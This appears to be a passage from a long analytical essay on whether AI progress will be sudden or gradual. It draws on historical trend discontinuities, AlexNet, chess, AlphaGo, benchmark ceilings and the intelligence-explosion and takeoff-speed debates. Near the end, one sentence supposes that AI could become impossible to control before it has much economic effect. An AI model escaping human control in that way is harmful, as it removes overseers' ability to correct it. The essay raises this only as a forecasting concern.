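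Penicillin also did not seem to work much better than the previous drug when patients took that drug. But penicillin treatment was far less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to accept it. AI Impacts therefore considered the total cost of treatment, including the suffering. It found no ready figures, but that cost was already falling fast. Doctors were still commonly using mercury shortly before the previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", was introduced. Penicillin was one of many large improvements in that period. Grace's comparison of the drugs is based on a tentative reading of the medical literature, so the trends in deaths and cases are firmer evidence.

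### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities that are good to have but aren't a product's main point, such as the size of a ship. The 16 metrics of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six metrics that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two jumps between them, neither large. This fits Grace's guess about metrics people care about. For example, the Paris Gun, which was meant to frighten Parisians, fired shells 25 miles up but was inaccurate and carried little explosive.

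The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the averages suggest. About half of all 88 jumps come from the heights of structures and the sizes of ships, and several of those metrics overlap almost completely. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser counts as a jump in three of them. Features are also easier to measure than value, so a jump in value could more easily go unnoticed.

Grace also found that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. At a glance, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggested that a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, though she had not checked this carefully. Some of this association comes from the method itself. If a metric has been gaining one unit a year and starts gaining twelve, the first year's gain is already an 11-year jump, even though no single advance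 was unusual at the new rate.

Most of the jumps came after 1800. This may be because technological progress sped up, or because earlier records are poor. The rate has not clearly kept rising, since seven of the nine robust events after 1900 happened by 1960.

### One trend in three, or once in a thousand years

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, but such jumps were rare in any given year. The average rate was only 0.001 per trend per year, or one every thousand years.

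The 32% and 0.1%-a-year figures differ because they cover different lengths of time. Many of the trends run for centuries. At a steady 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one jump is about 1% in a decade and 10% in a century, and it takes nearly four centuries to reach 32%. The yearly figure is also an average of each trend's own rate, so a trend with thousands of nearly empty early years counts as much as a short modern one. Pooling the years of all the trends instead gives a rate of only about 0.02% a year, even for jumps of every size, mostly because of those early years. Neither average is a good guide to a field moving as fast as AI.

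For human-level AI, a more useful figure is the chance that a particular level of ability falls within a jump. In Grace's data, large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of the new data points in an average trend but 14% of its total progress, because each added much more than a typical advance. If 99 advances add one unit each and one adds 16, the largest is 1% of the advances but about 14% of the progress. A level picked at random from the whole range would have about a 14% chance of falling inside it.

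In 2018, before most of this work was complete, AI Impacts judged the default chance of a particular large jump "quite low". After seeing the larger collection, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. She had earlier taken the shortage of good suggestions as a sign that few jumps existed, but the project later found many where it was not particularly looking. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so all these rates are probably too high for technology in general.

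### Sempere's estimate for AI

Sempere tried to avoid that bias with his sample of fifty technologies. He thought 12 of them had made big jumps: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA). His standard was quite different from AI Impacts'. He counted aviation because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them" (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*). AI Impacts' airspeed records begin with the Wrights, so its method can't count their flight as a jump. The only jump it found in those records came in 1956.

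Sempere also estimated how long a technology takes to jump. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the average wait from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump is 1,055 years, which gives about the same yearly rate as AI Impacts found. His earliest jump was printing, in 1450, and the next was petroleum, in 1850. If printing is left out and waits are measured from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later, the average falls to 88 years, with individual waits from 13 to 163 years. That suggests a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point. Sempere put the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump at roughly 10%, so the overall rate is again about 0.1% a year.

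For AI, Sempere raised both numbers, to a 30% chance of a big jump at some point and a 2% chance per year if one is going to happen, which together give 0.6% a year. He said he had no principled method for this and was drawing on his experience as a forecaster. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Shah started from the 24% of Sempere's technologies that had made a big jump and argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Both used the same fifty technologies, so most of the difference between 5% and 30% comes from their beliefs about AI.

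Sempere also divided his technologies into broad and narrow ones to test the suggestion that a broad field such as AI deserves a higher figure. Big jumps were equally common in both groups (24%), but medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group (29% versus 10%).

### Smooth trends and sudden consequences

In September 2021 Christiano debated these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expected a sudden takeoff. Christiano argued that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build it first. He therefore expected AI that transforms the world somewhat more slowly to come before AI that can transform it overnight.

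Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors, but denied that they must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not planes that flew a fifth as fast. He also expected that after any sudden takeoff, people could look back and find some quantity that had risen smoothly all along. He doubted that the route to advanced AI would be so obvious that everyone was already investing in it. Nuclear weapons support him on this point, because Christiano's argument depends on people trying to build the technology, and people don't try to build something they believe is impossible.

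They also disagreed about human evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are biologically similar to those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build reactors. Christiano replied that qualities nobody is trying to improve often change suddenly, and that evolution was not selecting for that sort of usefulness, whereas AI developers are. The many jumps in product features give his argument some support. Yudkowsky answered that if a few genetic changes could produce such a wide range of abilities, then designs with that property exist, and AI developers might come across one whatever they were aiming for.

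Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected using base rates here altogether. He argued that someone predicting what the first nuclear bomb would do should study the physics of nuclear explosions and spend little or no time on the first steam engine. Shah replied that a forecaster who could not do the calculation would still have had a reason to expect a jump, because the bomb relied on entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI. He thought much depended on whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do, and he was "pretty unconvinced" that it is.

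A commenter on Sempere's post argued more broadly that, with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, one can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. The commenter thought it hardly helped if a few specialists saw a number rise steadily while everyone else was surprised, and preferred to ask whether an advance was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. As an example, the commenter asked how continuous progress in large ships had looked to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth metrics. He counted radar as a big jump, even though it improved through many versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and because it sharply reduced the effectiveness of German submarines.

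His reply works for his own sample, which he judged by overall impression. It is less convincing for AI Impacts' figures, which measure departures from a trend rather than effects on people. Whether the first Atlantic flight looks smooth or sudden depends on the measure. The speed and range of planes had been rising for sixteen years, but the speed of crossing the ocean quadrupled in a day. A shipowner who followed aviation could have predicted this jump, but only because the width of the Atlantic was known. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its effects change abruptly, so smooth progress in AI abilities would give much less warning.

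## Whether AI milestones broke their trends

Only two of AI Impacts' case studies are about AI itself, one on image recognition and one on chess. AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years' worth of progress in either. It did not include Go, the game in which AI most surprised people in the 2010s. In 2018 AI Impacts acknowledged that it had not examined recent AI progress especially closely for discontinuities.

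### AlexNet and a trend of two points

The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in labeling photographs. A program had five guesses for each image and failed if none was right. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) give the winners' accuracy as 72%, 74% and 85%. The first two figures agree with those error rates, but the third matches the 15.3% error that AlexNet's developers reported and that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses.

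The error rate fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. At the 2011 rate, the 2012 fall would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures the jump using the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is surely harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. For each scale, the table gives the jump, a recalculation using the lower AlexNet figure, and the error rate that would have made a ten-year jump.

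| Scale | Jump at 16.4% | Jump at 15.3% | Error needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 3 years | impossible |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4 years | 5 years | 9.7% |
| Inverse of error rate | 6 years | 7 years | 13.3% |

On the plain error rate, even a program that labeled every image correctly in 2012 would have been less than ten years ahead of the trend, so no result could have counted as a substantial discontinuity on that scale.

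The other weakness is that the trend rests on a single year's gain. If the 2010 winner had mislabeled 26.6% of the images instead of 28.2%, AlexNet's jump in the plain error rate would have been almost eleven years. Two points can't show whether 2011 was a typical year or a slow one, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The data show that AlexNet's gain was about four times the previous year's, but they are little evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

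Later results suggest that AlexNet started a faster trend. The winning error rate fell by 9% of its value in 2011 and by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won. By 2015 the best system had an error rate of about 4.5%, an average fall of 35% a year since 2012, so AlexNet's improvement was typical of the years that followed. Grace found this pattern elsewhere, with a jump accompanying a lasting change in the rate of progress.

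*Performance Trends in AI* (2017), an outside survey, judged trends by how the graphs looked and identified breaks more readily. It described deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, as a discontinuous advance in speech recognition, but found that in natural language processing deep learning generally did no better than the existing trend.

### Thirty-four years of chess ratings

Progress in chess is much better documented. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware and gives each an Elo rating. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and treated the trend as linear. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of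 progress at the previous rate.

Even that jump came partly from hardware. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at about the same time. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a large jump then. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which is roughly how much larger the Swedish jump was than the jumps on the other lists. This suggests that the new computer contributed about 120 points and the new software the rest.

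*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, responds to readers who argued that chess programs' steady Elo gains are really exponential gains in quality. Either description gives the same size for a jump when it is measured in years of progress. Suppose programs gain 40 Elo points a year, which multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.26. A sudden gain of 160 points is then four years of progress on both the linear Elo trend and the exponential trend in odds. The number of years would change only if one expected the odds themselves to grow linearly, which they have not done.

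These data don't include the most famous event in computer chess, the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's Deep Blue. Deep Blue used specialized hardware, and the list covers only programs that ran on standard computers. Although the defeat seemed sudden to the public, the programs on the list improved at about their usual rate.

### How much of AlphaGo was hardware

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Some experts had expected the first of these wins to take another decade, while others had expected it much sooner. Some observers described that win as a decade ahead of the trend, but the decade came from the longer forecasts rather than from a trend.

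AlphaGo's method was new. It combined the kind of search that earlier programs relied on with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. Without search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs while running on a single machine. If those opponents had all been equally strong, this would be a lead of nearly 1,100 Elo points. Most of that lead probably came from the method, although the machine also had several graphics processors, which suit neural networks.

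The largest version of AlphaGo also used far more hardware than any earlier Go program was known to have used, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. When DeepMind ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, its rating ranged from about 2,200 (amateur strength) for the smallest version to well over 3,000 (professional strength) for the largest. The extra hardware was therefore worth at least 800 points.

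These two gains cannot be added to give AlphaGo's total advance, because they have different starting points. Running the best earlier programs on AlphaGo's largest cluster would be a cleaner comparison, but it would still leave out the hardware used in training. KataGo, a later program, plays like a strong amateur on one processor core while examining a single position per move, but only because far more computing went into training its network.

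It is even harder to say how many years of progress any jump represented. Go ranks are unevenly spaced, with the top ones apparently closer together. Grace (2020) explains in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that early ratings are partly informed guesses because programs seldom played in tournaments. Recent progress was also uneven. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the trend at the time to predict that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years. Progress then slowed, until neural networks brought another burst shortly before the news of AlphaGo's first win.

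AlphaGo was roughly on time or slightly late relative to the trend up to 2011, but early relative to the slower progress that followed. How early depends on where one starts the slow trend. One could reasonably estimate that it was anywhere from zero to about ten years ahead, which is too wide a range to be useful. AlphaGo also came from a team of 15 to 20 people, while some rival programs had one or two developers, so any such estimate would partly measure how much more DeepMind was willing to spend.

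### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also studied how long AI took to cross the human range, the span of performance on a task between a beginner and the best human. This does not require extrapolating a trend. If AI usually crosses the range quickly, a system that performs like a beginner is a sign that a superhuman one is close. The results below are in years and cover the period up to 2020.

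| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human | Progress beyond best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) | at least 14 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) | at least 3 |
| English draughts | about 4, under 10 | about 38 (1956–1994) | 13 |
| ImageNet labeling | over 14 | 3 (2012–2015) | at least 5 |

For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

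Many of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957 because a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program at beginner level that year, but he appears to give no source for it. The crossing ends when a program's rating on the Swedish list first passed the highest human rating. Ending with Deep Blue's win instead would give 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts the program Chinook as reaching the top in 1994, when it drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. AI Impacts considers the draughts data somewhat unreliable, but still puts the crossing at 33 years or more. Even with errors of several years, all three board games would still have taken decades.

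AI crossed the human range in image labeling in only three years, partly because of how AI Impacts defined that range. For the beginner level, it used the median accuracy of five people, including some friends of the researchers, which was 81%. The top level came from the better of two annotators who had practiced on a few hundred images, and who had an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody makes a career of labeling ImageNet images, whereas the best chess players have trained since childhood and are the strongest of a huge number of competitors. A labeler with comparable training might have stayed ahead of AI for longer.

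Board game programs improved for decades, but they spent most of that time well below professional level. A Go program was stronger than most hobbyists in 2011, and programs remained around the level of the strongest amateurs until 2015. AlphaGo then went from beating a professional to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months. After the first of those wins, Lee Sedol still said he could defeat it. For someone concerned with when AI surpasses the best experts, the useful warning in Go was closer to two years than to thirty.

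The length of the warning also depends on when people start trying. DeepMind's tests showed that more hardware could take the same Go program from amateur to professional strength. If people had first tried this method ten or twenty years later, with much cheaper computing, Go programs might have jumped from amateur to superhuman play in one step. The warning was shorter for Atari video games than for Go. AI was near human level on them only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 its typical score was well above human level.

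A profession whose best members have trained for decades resembles chess more than image labeling, so the range of human skill in it may be wide. But AI developers now have far more money and computing power than chess programmers had in 1957, so their systems may cross even a wide range quickly.

### When researchers stop at the record

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, may make progress look smoother than it is. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers often improve a system only until it beats the current record, because that is enough for a paper. His example is batch normalization, a relatively large advance that keeps the signals inside a neural network within a steady range during training. Greenblatt thinks that removing it from current systems would greatly harm their performance. Yet in the paper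 that introduced it, the record ImageNet error fell only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

Suppose a new technique could cut the error rate to 4%, but its inventors stop at 4.82%. Other researchers then adopt the technique and achieve the rest of the improvement over several papers. The error rate therefore falls in small steps, even though one idea made most of them possible. Greenblatt acknowledges that growing computing power explains some of the smooth progress, and that researchers sometimes beat a record by a wide margin. AlexNet did so in 2012, when every other team mislabeled at least a quarter of the images.

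He concluded that smooth benchmarks are weak evidence of smooth progress in a future with much more investment and different incentives. One commenter replied that the incentives may not be so different, because before human-level AI arrives, many people will presumably be trying very hard to make even tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology, which should fill in the curve then too. Another doubted that people search so efficiently, since a simple and powerful idea may go unnoticed for years. A third agreed that researchers' incentives add points to the curve, but thought this barely changed the chance of a jump just before human-level AI.

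The reply about incentives is persuasive where many companies compete on a measure that matters to customers, but weaker for an advance that one company keeps to itself. Outsiders then see a new score only when the company releases a model, so several small internal steps can look like one large jump if releases are far apart.

Developers can also affect the trend by choosing which results people see. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) explain in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparisons between leading models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight benchmarks of their choice. Developers can also train specifically for an influential test. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyzes this as a game in which a benchmark's designer sets the rules and competing developers then decide how much effort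 to put into raising their scores. A burst of such effort could raise a score suddenly without a matching jump in general ability, so incentives can make progress look more abrupt than it is, as well as smoother.

### Scores with a ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

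This is extremely fast progress, but two scores are not enough to tell whether it included a discontinuity. The gain could have come in one step or many, and there were no scores from before the launch to establish a trend. The two scores are also not fully comparable, because the problems changed in between. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* warns more generally that many choices in running a test affect the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

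A full set of scores would leave another problem, which is that a percentage cannot rise above 100. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem triple every quarter, starting at 1 to 27. Its score would follow this path:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Gain in points | – | 6 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 6 |

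The odds grow at a constant rate throughout, but the score seems to speed up and then stall. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would think progress had more than doubled its pace in the third quarter. The FrontierMath score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, which is about six triplings of the odds and is compatible with steady progress of this kind.

A benchmark score can barely reflect a large advance when it is already close to 100%. The FrontierMath score rose by an average of 6.6 points a month, so the remaining 2.4 points equal about eleven days of progress. A model that solved every problem the next day would be less than two weeks ahead of the linear trend, however much better it was than GPT-6 Astra. Converting scores to odds does not solve this, because a perfect score has infinite odds and would count as infinitely many years of progress.

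### Indices without a ceiling

An index that combines many benchmarks can avoid the ceiling, because new, harder tests can extend the scale as models saturate the old ones. Epoch AI's capability index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and uses the gap between them to explain the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out this approach and is the source of the 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024 mentioned earlier. That acceleration would not count as a discontinuity, because after a year at the new rate AI would be only 0.95 years ahead of the old trend, and the lead need not have come from a single model.

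Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind's own internal index had risen steadily, but that Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026, scored above the trend. Google credited the higher score to more computing and organizational investment. As with AlphaGo, the score may reflect greater spending as well as better methods. Converting the gap into years of progress would require its size and the slope of the earlier trend, and a score can be above trend by far less than ten years.

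Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. A month later, however, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and pace of recent models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. If AI is speeding up the work, the effect may appear as a steeper series of closely spaced gains, which AI Impacts' method would record as a faster trend.

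The ten-year threshold is hard to reach on any fast-moving metric and almost unreachable on the fastest AI trends. METR, which tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In 2026 two forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their estimates of this measure's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. At a doubling time of 4 months, a ten-year jump would require a model to handle tasks about a billion times longer than expected. AI Impacts would not count a one-year jump as a discontinuity, even though a model expected to manage a day's work would instead manage eight days' work.

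## Arguments that progress near human-level AI will be sudden

Base rates describe technology in general, and AI might be an exception. Grace therefore collected the reasons people gave for expecting a jump near human-level AI, many of which she had heard only in conversation. In February 2018 AI Impacts published eleven of them, each with a reply and a note on what would change the organization's mind. A successful argument had to explain why AI should be more prone to jumps than bridges or explosives. None of the eleven convinced AI Impacts, but it called the matter an open question because many thinkers on the topic disagreed. Grace wrote that she was "probably missing things", since many of those who had thought about it gave substantial probability to one project suddenly pulling away from the rest.

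### Apes, brains and one algorithm

Humans achieve vastly more than other apes, although the evolutionary distance between them is small. If returns rose suddenly somewhere near human intelligence during evolution, the same might happen in AI research. AI Impacts replied, as Christiano later did to Yudkowsky, that evolution was selecting for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, not for the activities humans are good at. Humans may not be disproportionately ahead in that ability. A designer who aimed directly at human-like success could probably have made creatures with chimp-sized brains that were only somewhat worse at it than humans. Human success may also owe more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence. The argument would be stronger if individual humans turned out to be far better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting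 for.

This reply depends on AI developers aiming directly at the abilities that matter, which they can only partly do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. If good judgment arises mainly as a by-product of other training, as technological skill did among apes, a sudden gain in it would be less surprising.

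People who think brain size is the main difference between humans and apes conclude that adding hardware should make AI disproportionately better. AI Impacts replied that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached human level. Progress would jump only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, for example because somebody found an algorithm that made much better use of existing computers. AlphaGo was a small case of this, since DeepMind could run its new method on a large cluster. Data on how brain size relates to particular skills could support or refute the argument.

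Some people suspect that general intelligence rests on a simple algorithm, because evolution found intelligence fairly quickly and because the mental moves needed for Go might be enough for a large class of intellectual work. A simple invention takes few steps to find, so if it is also very valuable, each step should bring a large gain. A jump is more likely if researchers haven't found the algorithm yet. If it is deep learning, further progress would come mostly from adding hardware, which usually happens gradually.

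AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. It would accept the argument if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Its later collection of 38 trends doesn't provide that evidence, because it compares kinds of metric rather than simple and complicated inventions. The argument would fail if human-level AI needed many separate advances, each useful on its own.

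### The first of its kind

AI Impacts leaves out jumps such as the number of roller coasters in the world going from zero to one, which it considers common and uninteresting. But a new technology might also start high on a measure that people care about. The first airplane was already 40 feet wide, and the first AGI might already be very useful. People who expect this point out that AGI would be unusually novel and that a mature version would have enormous effects. Some add that AGI cannot come in working but low-quality versions, though AI Impacts said it did not understand the basis for this claim.

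AI Impacts replied that an important new quality would also move some broader, older metric. For example, an AI that suddenly transformed the economy would raise the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for a long time. A technology that started at a high level of an important new quality would therefore appear as an ordinary discontinuity in the older metric, and those are rare. AI Impacts also observed that humans have a limited but working form of general intelligence, so limited versions are possible. It asked for historical evidence that valuable technologies start at a high level.

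AI Impacts' own later research includes at least one technology that started high on an interesting metric. Nonstop transatlantic flight began at 106 knots, and the broader metric of passenger speed across the Atlantic jumped by about 350 years of progress. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' 2018 claim that probably no technology does this.

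Some people saw AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system, which would suggest that similar technologies are prone to jumps. AI Impacts had not investigated this, but it doubted that anyone had been trying hard to improve on that measure, and thought that a single jump among the many areas of AI would change little. If recent AI progress had included a substantial jump on a metric that people had already been working on, AI Impacts would have expected more jumps around AGI. It would also have taken the popular expectation of sudden AI progress more seriously, even without a good explicit argument for it. Its later case studies of image recognition and chess found no such jump, and the evidence on Go is ambiguous.

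### Many copies at once

One argument is that a company that has built one AGI can make a huge number of copies with little extra effort, which might look like a sudden increase in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused. All software is easy to copy, and a new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces an audio player that is only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

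The way AI companies now work supports this reply. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. A better model there replaces a large workforce of somewhat weaker ones. The argument would hold if a new model were far better than the one it replaced, but that would already be a jump in quality.

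A more specific version compares the computing needed to search for an AGI design, to train a system with that design, and to run it. If searching takes much more computing than training, and training much more than running, then whoever finds the design will have enough hardware to train it quickly and run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts again answered that the copies would replace somewhat worse software, unless the search found a design much better than the previous one. It was less confident in this answer and said it might have missed a stronger form of the argument.

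### Thresholds in usefulness

By the time a machine is good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, it may be far better than a person at some parts. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough in all conditions might be vastly better than a human at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might jump when such cars become common, and many abilities might jump in the same way when AI can replace people generally.

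AI Impacts replied that one kind of process often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job. For example, drivers already let computers navigate, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. Not every strength can be used this way, since a human driver cannot use a computer's reaction speed. The argument for sudden progress would be stronger if there were some reason people working alongside AI could not use most of its strengths.

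Value can also jump while the technology improves gradually. A boat that gets slightly better each year becomes much more useful in the year it can first reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an example in which value for money changes much less than value, because the price rises too. Suppose guns now fire at 100 meters per second, and one that fires at 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one just short of that speed. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. The speed of guns might jump, but buyers would pay far more for the better gun.

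AI Impacts called this reply theoretical, though nuclear weapons fit it. Their power per kilogram jumped, while their power per dollar apparently did not. The reply also works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and nobody knows this for AI. AI Impacts still wanted a further reason to think that AGI in particular has such a threshold.

The last of the eleven arguments is that humans do most of the world's valuable work, so going from slightly worse than humans to slightly better could be a large step in value even without any special technical advance. AI Impacts replied that human skill varies a great deal, and that the gap between people and machines varies from task to task. AI would therefore overtake people gradually, one person and one task at a time, unless an employer had to choose entirely people or entirely AI. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human skill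 turned out to be very narrow for some ability that matters in almost all work. Programs took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, which supports the reply, although Go programs crossed the professional part of that range in 19 months.

### Feedback and the growth equation

The best-known argument is the intelligence explosion. Human brains produce most of the world's intelligence, and people have not been able to improve them much, whereas AI can help improve AI. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough, for long enough, to dominate events. It asked for either a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or a quantitative model of it that implied very fast growth.

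The simplest model is the equation

dA/dt = A^k

where A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is how strongly capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. The table starts each case at A = 1 and measures time in years.

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
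| k = 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

When k is between 0 and 1, capability rises by more each year, but its percentage growth slows. With k = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With k = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With k above 1, the doublings get shorter, and capability in the model becomes infinite after 1/(k − 1) years, which is ten years for k = 1.1 and one year for k = 2. In reality, some limit, such as the supply of chips, would slow growth before then.

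The curve for k = 2 is smooth. Its growth follows one rule throughout, so anyone who knew the rule could have forecast the value of 100. The row for k = 1 shows what a forecaster would predict by assuming that the initial growth rate would never change. That forecast reaches 100 after 4.6 years, while the k = 2 curve reaches it after 0.99 years, about 3.6 years earlier. Although capability grows a hundredfold within a year, AI Impacts would not count this as a ten-year jump.

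A break requires something more, such as a sudden change in k. Suppose k is 0.5 until A reaches 4 and 2 from then on. At that moment A's rate of increase jumps from 2 a year to 16, though A itself does not jump. Sammy Martin makes this point in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. Martin thinks the feedback argument shows that progress will be very fast once AI surpasses humans at everything relevant, including AI research. An argument for a discontinuity must also show that self-improvement goes abruptly from impossible to possible. This would happen if systems below some threshold made a few improvements and then stopped, while systems just above it kept improving. Otherwise, AI that speeds up research slightly will come before AI that speeds it up enormously.

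### Two ways of asking whether takeoff is slow

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, written at about the same time as Grace's collection, reached a similar conclusion by considering economic growth. He expected AI that could raise world output by 50% a year to arrive before AI that could double it in a year, probably years earlier rather than months. On this view, a slow takeoff means AI changes the world earlier, because weaker systems already have large effects. The essay is also the source of the common test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

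AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same fourfold rule to estimates of past world output and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period, though records for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution followed the rule, so it counts as slow. Christiano has given about a 30% chance that AI will fail his test.

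The test measures speed, not continuity. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a hypothetical AI that is a perfect substitute for human workers and whose output triples every year. This table shows the example with human output fixed at 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Total output | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
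| Growth in total | – | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. AI output follows an unbroken exponential in both cases. Even in the slow case, AI would have little visible effect on the economy before year 2 or 3. AI could also become impossible to control before it had much effect on output, and the result of the test would then come too late.

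Martin asks what makes some technologies advance suddenly. Progress is usually continuous because most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. Martin gives two kinds of exception. Flight advanced suddenly partly because few people were working on it, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Nuclear weapons did because a chain reaction doesn't work at all until several pieces are in place. Many well-funded companies are now working on AI, so the first exception hardly applies, and the remaining dispute is about whether AI also needs several pieces in place before it works.

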